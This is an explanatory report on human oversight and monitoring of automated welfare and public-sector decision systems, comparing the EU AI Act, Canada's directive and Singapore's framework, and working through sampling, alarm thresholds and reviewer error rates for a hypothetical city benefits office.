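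General-purpose systems raise a different problem, because their providers often present them as suitable for almost anything. Under the draft, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, warns that this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise uses in areas such as recruitment and public sector decisions and could not undo this with a clause in their terms of service. The standard seems fair for a provider that markets its assistant to benefits offices, but it is harder to justify for one that has never mentioned them.

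The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. By early October, the Commission had published only the draft.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 sets out the human oversight that every high-risk system needs. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026.

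Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system and its interface so that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. A list of 500 names with no other information would probably not meet this requirement.

Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the city's supplier has to consider caseworkers who approve freezes in bulk. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so it does little to excuse selling an inaccurate system.

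Under paragraph 3, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the supplier could prevent the software from freezing more than 600 payments without a manager's approval, and also tell the city to have a caseworker check each file. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

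Paragraph 4 lists what those people must be able to do:

| Ability | In the city's benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it often misreads irregular wages, and notice when freezes jump from 500 to 1,500 |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that one's own agreement may be a habit |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of ineligibility or only a place in a ranking |
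| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Continue a payment that the system recommends freezing |
| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | Hold the monthly list while payments continue |

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act does not say how long a check should take or how many errors it should catch. One city could spend 20 minutes on each file and another two minutes, and both could claim that their oversight was commensurate with the risk. The Act clearly separates high-risk systems from others but does not set levels of risk within that class. This lets a provider adapt oversight to very different systems, but it also gives an inspector few standards for identifying poor oversight.

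Only paragraph 5 specifies how many people must check a system's result. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport.

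The word "separately" is important. Suppose trained checkers each accept one false match in 10. If two checkers make their mistakes independently, only one false match in 100 will get past both. But if the second checker can see that the first has approved the match, or if the same blurred image misleads both, the figure may be closer to one in 10.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can treat the two-person check as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception can remove the second checker where a mistake would do the most damage. The Act does not limit this exception to emergencies. There is a good argument for an emergency exception, because a police officer searching for an abducted child may not have time to find a colleague.

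### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to uses on the Annex III list and a year later to AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force days before 2 August 2026.

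The case for the delay is that providers did not yet know what they had to do. The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but issued only a draft, more than three months late. The technical standards for meeting the requirements were late too. A provider that built its oversight tools in early 2026 might have had to rebuild them a year later. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, in the newsletter datalawgy, suggests that the postponement may make up for the Commission's lateness.

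The argument against the delay is that it harms the people the duties are meant to protect. If nobody reviewed the city's freezes, there would be about 1,600 wrongful freezes and 16 lost homes over the 16 extra months. The delay would not cause all of this harm, because the Act's duties would not have prevented every error, and data protection and administrative law still apply in the meantime.

A delay may also have effects after 2027. The European Commission notes that, before the Omnibus, the Act applied to systems already in use by 2 August 2026 only if their design later changed significantly, although systems for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the cut-off moves with the start date, private companies will have 16 more months to introduce systems that must comply only if their design later changes significantly.

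The argument from missing standards is stronger for some duties than for others. A supplier may well need a standard to know how to test its interface, but the city could choose a trained caseworker now and give her the authority to overrule the system, without waiting for a standard.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's directive applies to federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, including simple software that follows fixed rules. A system is still covered if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive would not bind a city, but the benefits system is a useful test of it.

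A department first completes an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV.

The government proposed a rewrite of the directive in November 2024 and amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the improvements. The requirements below appear both in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and in the proposal, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

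| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical impact | Little or none, reversible and brief | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person must make the final decision | A person must make the final decision |
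| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Also individual reasons for any refusal |

The experts may come from universities, other public bodies, non-governmental organisations or private contractors. They review the system before it goes into use, and the department publishes their review or a summary. A level III system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

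Under the 2024 proposal, people would take part in quality assurance at levels I and II and be able to override the system's decisions. At levels III and IV, they would review its decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The explanation for a refusal would include the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. For example, a recipient who learned that the system had counted her December overtime as regular income could immediately point out the error.

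The city's system could be at level II or level III. The levels describe the impacts a decision will "likely" have, and a wrongful freeze will likely leave a person without money for three weeks, which is a moderate and reversible impact. Losing a home is hard to reverse, and perhaps irreversible, but it is rare.

At level II, all 500 freezes could take effect without anyone reviewing them first, while at level III a person would have to decide on each one. At 20 minutes per file, this would take about 167 hours a month, roughly the workload of one full-time caseworker.

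### Singapore's grid

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) is voluntary and aimed mainly at companies. It describes three arrangements: a human in the loop, a human over the loop (its term for "on the loop"), and a human out of the loop, where the system acts and no human can override it.

To choose between them, an organisation uses a grid to rate the probability and severity of possible harm to an individual as high or low. One of the framework's examples is an online shop that recommends food to its customers. A poor recommendation does little harm because customers can ignore it, so the shop can keep humans out of the loop.

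The grid does not assign an arrangement to each of its four cells, so organisations can weigh other factors, such as whether the harm is physical or reversible and whether human involvement is practical. In high-speed financial trading, for instance, no person could approve each transaction in time.

The city's two main harms belong in opposite corners of the grid, since late payments are likely but less severe and lost homes are severe but unlikely. If the city bases the level of control on the more severe harm, a caseworker will have to approve every freeze.

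The city could also use different arrangements for different people. Suppose 100 of the 500 recipients are behind on their rent. A caseworker could decide those 100 cases in about 33 hours a month, while the other freezes took effect by default unless a supervisor stopped them. This would direct the most careful checks to the households most likely to be evicted. But the city would need to know who was behind on rent, and it would still wrongly delay payments to some of the other 400.

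### The three schemes compared

| | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Binding on federal departments | Voluntary |
| Basis of the class | Intended purpose | Score on a questionnaire | Probability and severity of harm |
| Who classifies | The provider | The department | The organisation using the system |
| What the class settles | Whether the Act requires human oversight | Whether a person must make the final decision | Whether a person is in, over or out of the loop |
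| The city's system | High-risk, with effective oversight in no fixed form | Level II, where the system may freeze payments alone, or level III, where a person decides | In the loop if lost homes decide the matter, perhaps over the loop if late payments do |

The EU's rules are the firmest about which class the city falls into, but they are also the vaguest about what its caseworkers must do. Canada's rules for each level are clear, but the city could argue for either of two levels.

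### Jumps at the boundaries

Any scheme that sorts systems into classes will treat some very similar systems differently. The EU Act, for example, defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. If officials wrote the rule that freezes payments when declared income and tax records differ by more than a tenth, and the software only applies it, the software probably isn't an AI system under the Act. None of the high-risk duties would then apply, although a family that wrongly lost its rent money would be harmed just as much. Canada's directive covers both software that applies written rules and software that infers its output.

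The Annex III list creates similar gaps. The European Commission does not count tax relief as a benefit under the list's entry on public benefits. A system that withdraws a benefit of €100 a month from a family is high-risk, but one that withdraws €100 a month in tax relief from the same family falls outside that entry.

Sharp boundaries let a supplier find out which duties will apply before it builds a system. If every duty rose gradually with the risk, the supplier and the regulator could argue about each one. A boundary can also encourage better design. For example, the city's supplier might drop the recommendation and show caseworkers only the two income figures, which would leave more of the judgement to them. But the change would achieve nothing if the software still displayed 500 of the names in red.

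Lawmakers can keep the risk classes but reduce the jumps in required control between them. The proposed rewrite in Canada would require that people be able to override decisions even at the lowest levels, so a system that just misses level III would still have some human control.

### Organisations that classify themselves

All three schemes rely on organisations to classify their own systems, and a lower class usually saves them money. In the EU, a provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in a public database. Market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission also encourages buyers to check the database, which the city could easily do before it signs a contract.

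Canada's questionnaire has had a more basic weakness. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer whenever they did not know the right one. A department that had never asked how long recipients could manage without a payment would get a lower score than one that had asked and learned the answer was four days. Requiring the highest-scoring answer instead would give departments a reason to find out.

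Outside review can correct some of these errors. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at levels II to IV need peer review. Under the 2024 proposal, the reviewers would examine the completed questionnaire as well as the system. But a project that wrongly scores itself at level I gets no peer review, so the most important errors could go unreviewed.

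### Many small harms

A system can do a lot of damage without seriously harming any one person. Suppose an error in the city's tax relief system costs 40,000 households €3 a month each. Together they lose €1.44 million a year, but few of them would appeal over €3. A scheme that classifies systems by how badly they affect an individual will put this one in the lowest class, and the EU's list leaves it out.

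Small harms can also add up for one person. A benefit recipient might wait two weeks because one tool sent her application to the wrong office, miss an appointment because another mistranslated her letter, and give up because a third cut off her call. Each tool may be exempt or in a low-risk class. The draft EU guidelines assess systems together when they jointly influence a single decision, but do not add up the effects of separate decisions on the same person.

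Lowering the threshold enough to catch all these tools would be expensive and would make the serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. The city would do better to estimate the total harm from each low-class system once a year and to record complaints by person as well as by system.

### Autonomy and severity

Autonomy, or how much a system does before anyone can step in, is separate from the severity of the harm it could cause, so a single scale from low to high cannot describe both. A spam filter is highly autonomous but rarely does serious harm. A tool that advises judges on prison sentences has little autonomy but could contribute to a grave injustice.

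In Canada and Singapore, the level of risk helps to determine how much autonomy a system may have. In the EU, autonomy does not affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, but under Article 14 it is one of the factors that determine how strong oversight must be. The EU approach works better when a decision must be made too fast for a human, as with a car's emergency brake, while Canada's is better at stopping a department from automating serious decisions just because it can.

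Canada's approach depends on what "final decision" means in practice. A caseworker who approves freezes without reviewing them makes the decisions only formally. The city could measure human control more realistically by counting the freezes that take effect without anyone having opened the recipient's file. If 450 out of 500 freezes take effect this way, the system is close to fully autonomous, even if a caseworker formally approves each one.

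### The cost to small deployers

Much of the cost of oversight is fixed, however many people a system affects. Suppose training, documentation and the impact assessment cost €50,000 a year. The city, with 10,000 recipients, would pay €5 per recipient, while a town with 200 would pay €250. At the city's rates, the town's system would recommend about 10 freezes a month, two of them wrongful. Checking all 10 files would take less than three and a half hours, so the town's main burden would be the fixed costs.

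Exempting small deployers would give recipients in the town less protection than recipients in the city, even though each faces the same risk and losing a home is just as serious in either place. It would also reduce the supplier's incentive to build good oversight tools for its smaller customers.

Sharing the work would be fairer. Article 14 already allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, and the provider could then spread their cost across all its customers. Fifty small towns with 200 recipients each could also employ a joint team to train their caseworkers and examine unusual results. Together they would have as many recipients as the city, and the fixed cost could fall to about €5 per recipient if they used the same system in the same way. Each town would still need someone with the authority to stop its own freezes, because a joint team in another town may be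 unavailable when a freeze needs to be stopped.

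## Monitoring a system while it is in use

The city rated the system's risks by testing it on old files, and those ratings can become outdated soon after the system goes into use. Suppose a delivery company opens a warehouse and hires several hundred benefit recipients for irregular shifts. Because the system often misreads irregular wages, wrongful freezes might rise from 100 a month to 150, even though nobody has changed the software. To detect such changes, the city has to monitor the system, which means collecting and checking information on its behaviour and effects while it is in use. The office needs records, people to check them, and a rule for when to act on the results.

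### Logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the logs must help people recognise when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. According to DATUREX, a German data protection firm, these logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

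The provider of a benefits system has to work out what the logs should contain. A useful log would include the software version, the income figures the system read, the score, the recommendation, and the caseworker's decision. Without the income figures, the office could see in June that the system had recommended a freeze in March, but not that it had used last year's tax record.

Article 26(6), as reproduced by Springlex, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Six months may be too short for the city. If a recipient wins her appeal nine months after a freeze, the office may already have deleted the record that would explain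 the error. The office would do better to keep each log until the recipient can no longer appeal.

Logs are also of little use if nobody can find them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. The city could test its own logs in an afternoon by asking a caseworker to reconstruct one freeze from last winter.

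These duties begin in December 2027. If the city starts using its system before then and nobody significantly changes the design, the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the city until August 2030 to comply.

### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its system after selling it, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

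A provider can notice some problems sooner than any single customer could. Suppose 20 cities of the same size use the system, and each freezes payments to 25 people a month from a small ethnic group. One city would need six months to collect 150 such cases, but the provider could collect them in nine days. The provider can do this only if the cities send it their results, so each contract should say what the city will send and how often.

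The duty to monitor is narrower in policing. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that post-market monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement. The provider of a face recognition system may therefore learn little about false matches that led to arrests, and has to rely more on what the police choose to tell it.

Small providers are not exempt from the rules on logging or post-market monitoring, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin. The European Union made this change so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This will probably suit unusual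 systems better, but it will also make providers' plans harder for inspectors to compare.

The chapter containing Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the Article 72 duty probably has little practical effect before then.

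### Three layers of people

Someone who handles individual cases will miss some problems that are obvious in the totals, and vice versa. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

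People in each layer follow the same steps: they monitor, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The paper illustrates this with an invented employer whose AI system scores recorded job interviews. One part of the system transcribes what applicants say, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates their suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score.

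| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
| Monitors | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Scores by group over time, and measures of fairness | Problems that the others report |
| Assesses | Whether the score is usable for this applicant | Whether the system works properly for each group | Whether the problem is a fairness issue |
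| Can intervene by | Ignoring the score and judging the applicant herself | Warning the others or stopping the scoring | Warning the others, stopping the scoring or proposing a solution |

Suppose an applicant with a strong accent scores 35%. The hiring manager sees a warning that the transcript is unreliable, watches the video and invites him to an interview. This helps one applicant, but if she also reports the problem, the technician can check whether other applicants with the same first language have low scores, and the compliance officer can judge whether the employer is discriminating.

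The researchers noticed while filling in the example that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. They concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions. Another weakness is that the example sets no threshold at which anyone must act. Everyone relies on training and discretion, so a technician under pressure to fill vacancies could watch one group's scores fall for months without stopping the system.

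The paper also describes monitoring as a search for signals, which can fail because the information is missing, people don't notice it, or they misread it. In the benefits office, the number of freezes among shift workers might be missing from the dashboard, or it might be on the ninth page, where staff overlook it. An analyst might also see the number rise and wrongly assume that more shift workers were cheating.

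### What to measure

No single measure reveals every kind of harm to people's rights:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Wrongful freezes that fall more heavily on one group | Groups that nobody records, and errors that the checkers also make |
| Overrides | Recommendations that caseworkers reject | Errors that caseworkers accept |
| Complaints | Harm soon after it happens, including kinds nobody expected | People who do not know how to complain or are afraid to |
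| Reversals on appeal | Errors that an independent body has confirmed | People who never appeal, and recent errors that are still awaiting a ruling |
| Drift in the input data | Recipients or records that differ from those in the original test | Errors that arise while the data stay the same, such as after a change in the law |

Error rates are the most direct measure, but they depend on what the office divides by. Suppose 110 of the 500 monthly freezes affect the city's largest minority and 22 of those are wrongful, while 78 of the other 390 are wrongful. In both groups, 20% of freezes are wrongful. But the minority makes up 2,000 of the 10,000 recipients, so 1.1% of its members wrongly lose a payment each month, compared with just under 1% of everyone else. Because a system can look fair by one rate and unfair by the other, the office should report both.

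The number of overrides is hard to interpret on its own. If caseworkers reject 80 recommendations in January and 20 in June, the system may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the files. Somebody has to check a sample of the recommendations they accepted to tell the difference.

Complaint figures can misrepresent who is being harmed because they leave out people who never complain or appeal. Suppose 80% of wrongly frozen recipients in the majority complain, but only 40% of those in the minority do, perhaps because the letter is in a language they read poorly. The office then receives about 62 justified complaints from the majority and 9 from the minority. The minority makes up 20% of recipients but only 13% of these complaints, so it appears to be wrongly frozen less often than the majority, although it actually suffers 22% of the wrongful freezes.

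Drift in the input data can give the earliest warning, since the office can detect it before anyone is harmed. The office could have seen the share of recipients with irregular wages rise in the month the warehouse opened. But drift only shows that something has changed, and many changes are harmless.

### How many files to check

A random sample of files can reveal errors that nobody complained about. The size of the sample depends on how rare the errors are. If a wrongful freeze of some kind occurs in a share p of files, the chance that a single file does not contain one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n files contains one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that last figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

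n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

| How often the error occurs | Files to check | Time at 20 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 199 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 hours |

The city already knows that 20% of its system's recommendations are wrong, so it does not need a sample to find an error. The formula is more useful for errors nobody suspects. For example, a software update might make the system treat a hospital stay as a failure to report income. If this error caused 2% of freezes, the office would very probably find a case by checking 149 files.

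If the office finds nothing in 149 files, the error probably occurs in fewer than 2% of files, but it may still occur. The formula also assumes that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, they will spot an error that occurs in 2% of files in only about 1% of them, so the office needs to check 299 files.

Small groups require much more work. If a group makes up 5% of recipients and 5% of freezes, the office would have to draw about 2,980 cases at random to see 149 from that group. That means reading every freeze for six months, or about 993 hours of work. If the office knew who belonged to the group, it could read just the group's 149 files, which would take 50 hours. It would still have to wait six months for them, because only 25 people in the group have their payments frozen each month.

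Showing that a group fares worse than others is harder still. If wrongful freezes fell evenly, the minority would receive 20 of every 100, but chance would move this number up or down by about four in a typical month. The 22 it received is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. After a year at the same share, the minority would have received 264 wrongful freezes instead of the expected 240. Chance would typically move that total by about 14, so the difference would be suggestive but not conclusive. If the minority received 35 out of 100, one month would be enough to raise the alarm.

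### When to raise the alarm

Any alarm will sometimes go off by chance. If each recipient had an independent 5% chance of a freeze, the monthly total would vary around 500 with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 22. If the office investigated whenever the total was more than two standard deviations from 500 (below about 456 or above about 544), it would have a false alarm in about one month out of 20. If it watched 20 separate measures this way, it would have about one false alarm a month, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

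With a threshold of three standard deviations, the 20 measures together would produce a false alarm only about once in 18 months. But the office would have missed the effect of the warehouse, because 50 extra wrongful freezes would have brought the total to 550, and the alarm would go off only above 565.

The choice between these thresholds should depend on how severe the harm is. Suppose the council still counts a lost home as 200 late payments, and thinks an investigation is worth doing if it prevents 10 late payments. An investigation with a 5% chance of saving one home is equally worthwhile, since 5% of 200 is 10. The office should therefore investigate a possible cause of evictions on much weaker evidence than a possible cause of delays.

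The office also needs a larger sample where the harm is worse, because it should look for rarer errors there. For the 400 monthly freezes of people who are up to date with their rent, it might accept a sample large enough to find errors that occur 2% of the time. For the 100 people who are behind on their rent, it might want to find errors that occur 0.5% of the time. That takes 598 files, or six months of checking every file in the group. Sampling is too slow to protect these people, which is another reason to have a caseworker decide each of their cases.

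Lost homes are an even worse basis for an alarm. They follow about one freeze in 500, so the office would have to track 1,497 freezes, three months' worth, for a 95% chance of seeing one. By then, about three households would have lost their homes. The office should still investigate every eviction it learns of, but its routine alarms should go off earlier, for example when a payment is still frozen a week before the rent is due.

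### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for detecting welfare fraud but eventually abandoned it. The system, Smart Check, assessed applications for social assistance. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 data points and learned from historical data which applications were more likely to need further investigation. An employee then checked the applications it flagged.

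*Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a newsletter by Mark, a futurist who advises governments and companies, identifies the model as an explainable boosting machine. Such a model mostly adds up separate contributions from each data point, so staff can see which data points raised an applicant's score. Mark also reports that none of the 15 data points was a sensitive characteristic.

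Leaving out sensitive characteristics did not make the system fair. Before the pilot, the city tested it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The tests revealed bias, which according to Mark was at first against migrants and men. The city revised the system, partly by giving some past cases more weight in training, and then piloted it on real applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system.

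If the system first disadvantaged men and later women, the correction may have shifted the errors from one group to the other. This could easily happen because changing the weights changes every applicant's score. The people who applied during the pilot may also have differed from those in the historical data. Either way, the city could not have relied on its earlier tests alone.

Amsterdam invested "a vast amount of time and money" in the project, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city still ended it after concluding from the pilot that the system was neither fair nor effective. Amsterdam had announced in the register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens. This helped, because a city that asks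 only whether its system works can always decide that the system needs another revision.

The pilot supports the conclusion that a system still needs monitoring after careful design and testing. Critics drew broader conclusions. Mark thinks the project proved that algorithms can discriminate faster and with greater confidence. The failure of one model does not establish this, because we would also need to know how often caseworkers discriminate without a model. The journalists ask whether a risk assessment algorithm can ever be fair, which is a better question, but one pilot cannot answer it either.

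Outsiders could examine the system because Amsterdam had kept old versions of it. After a public records request, the city disclosed several versions, along with data on how the system had evaluated real applicants.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Monitoring also puts people's rights at risk, because a benefits office cannot compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to them. Many people would reasonably object to the office recording their ethnicity or disabilities. An employee could misuse these records, a hacker could steal them, and a future government could use them for something else. But without them, the office may discriminate for years without anyone being able to prove it.

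EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Gender and age are not among them, so Amsterdam could look for bias against women without facing this restriction. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special categories to find and correct bias. In 2026, the Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, such as the city, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

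The data must be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union also attaches these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the user protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the user documents that access.
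- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The user deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The user records why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The permission is already in force, but Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so a city that would rather not know can choose not to check.

The restriction on sharing data is the condition that makes monitoring most difficult. The city cannot send its supplier a list of recipients with their ethnicity, so 20 cities cannot pool their files to study a small group. Each city could probably still count its own wrongful freezes by group and send only the totals, if the numbers are large enough that nobody could recognise an individual.

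The rule on deletion should also be read to mean that a bias counts as corrected only after the revised system has been tested in use. If Amsterdam had used special categories of personal data to correct its model and deleted them the next day, it could not have checked whether the correction worked.

Sampling can limit the intrusion, but only partly. To find 149 people from a group that makes up 5% of recipients, the office has to learn the group membership of about 2,980 people. It could ask them in a voluntary survey and give the answers to a small team with no power over payments. Some people would refuse, and those who distrust the office most may be the ones it treats worst, so the team should treat a reassuring result with caution. The case for such a survey is strong when people could lose their homes, but it would be hard to justify asking anyone about their religion to check a chatbot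 that gives the office's opening hours.

### Watching the staff

Logs of what happens to recipients also record what caseworkers do. They can show who accepted a recommendation, when, and after how many minutes.

Supervisors need this information to notice, for example, when a caseworker accepts 200 freezes in an hour. But managers can also use the log to rank staff by speed, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's outputs quickly. Caseworkers might also start leaving files open during breaks, which would improve the figures without helping any recipient.

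The main protection in the AI Act is that deployers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Act does not require their consent, although data protection law also applies and national labour law may give them more say. The city could go further by reporting figures by team, hiding individual names unless there is a specific reason to investigate, and agreeing with staff representatives not to use the logs in decisions about pay or promotion.

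Even a complete log can only show how long a caseworker had a file open. The city can find out whether she would have noticed an error in it only by testing her on files where it already knows the right answer.

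## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

A caseworker who reviews recommendations from the city's system can continue payments that it would wrongly freeze, but she can also overturn correct freezes. Her review is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### What a reviewer needs

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), draws on research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues to list four conditions for effective review. Reviewers need a means of intervening, the information to evaluate an output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also asks organisations to provide enough time and training, and to choose people with expertise in the field.

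The city has to give the caseworker some information that the system did not use or produce. If the system used last year's tax record and she sees only that record and a score, she will probably make the same mistake as the system. A recent payslip or a phone call to the recipient would reveal the error.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement. A caseworker can confirm in seconds that a letter has the right name on it, but she needs longer to confirm that irregular wages explain a gap between two income figures. If the city gives her 40 hours a month to review 500 files, she has less than five minutes for each.

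Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being penalised. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many processed notices without a proper review. The EDPS points out that the staff had the power and the understanding to override the system.

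A city could create a milder version of this problem by accident. If caseworkers have to write a page of reasons to continue a payment but can freeze it with a click, busy caseworkers will freeze more payments. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but it does not mention time or penalties for disagreeing with the system. A deployer would have to interpret "support" as covering both.

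### When review reduces errors

Three rates determine how many errors remain after review:

- e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- f is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns.

If a system gets a share e of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs, the final error rate is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. The first term is the errors she misses, and the second is the errors she adds.

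Suppose a national benefits agency's system recommends 10,000 freezes and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the 500 errors, which leaves 300. If they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct freezes, they add 285 errors. The total rises from 500 to 585, so the agency would have made fewer mistakes without the reviewers. If they overturn only 1% of the correct freezes, they add 95 errors and the total falls to 395.

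Review reduces the number of errors when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. The more accurate the system is, the harder this becomes, because the reviewer has more correct outputs to spoil:

| System's error rate | How many times larger d must be than f | Highest f at which review helps, if d is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

In the city, 20% of recommended freezes are wrong, so even mediocre review helps. If caseworkers correct 40% of the 100 wrongful freezes and overturn 3% of the 400 correct ones, the number of errors falls from 100 to 72, made up of 60 wrongful freezes and 12 people who keep a payment they are not entitled to.

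The formula counts all errors equally, which a benefits office should not do. In the national agency's worse case, review increased total errors to 585 but reduced wrongful freezes from 500 to 300. The agency would be right to keep its reviewers if it considers wrongly freezing a payment at least one and a half times as bad as wrongly continuing one. That condition is easy to meet when a freeze can cause a family to lose its home.

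The formula also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. If caseworkers catch every case of mistaken identity but never notice misread wages, d might average 40% while shift workers get no protection. Reviewers also can correct only the cases that reach them. The city's caseworkers see only the 500 recommended freezes, so they can't find errors among the 9,500 recipients whose payments the system recommends continuing.

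### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes it as accepting a system's incorrect advice without questioning it or looking for more information. A caseworker shows automation bias if she freezes a payment on the system's recommendation despite a payslip in the file that contradicts it, or if she overlooks an obvious problem because the system didn't flag it.

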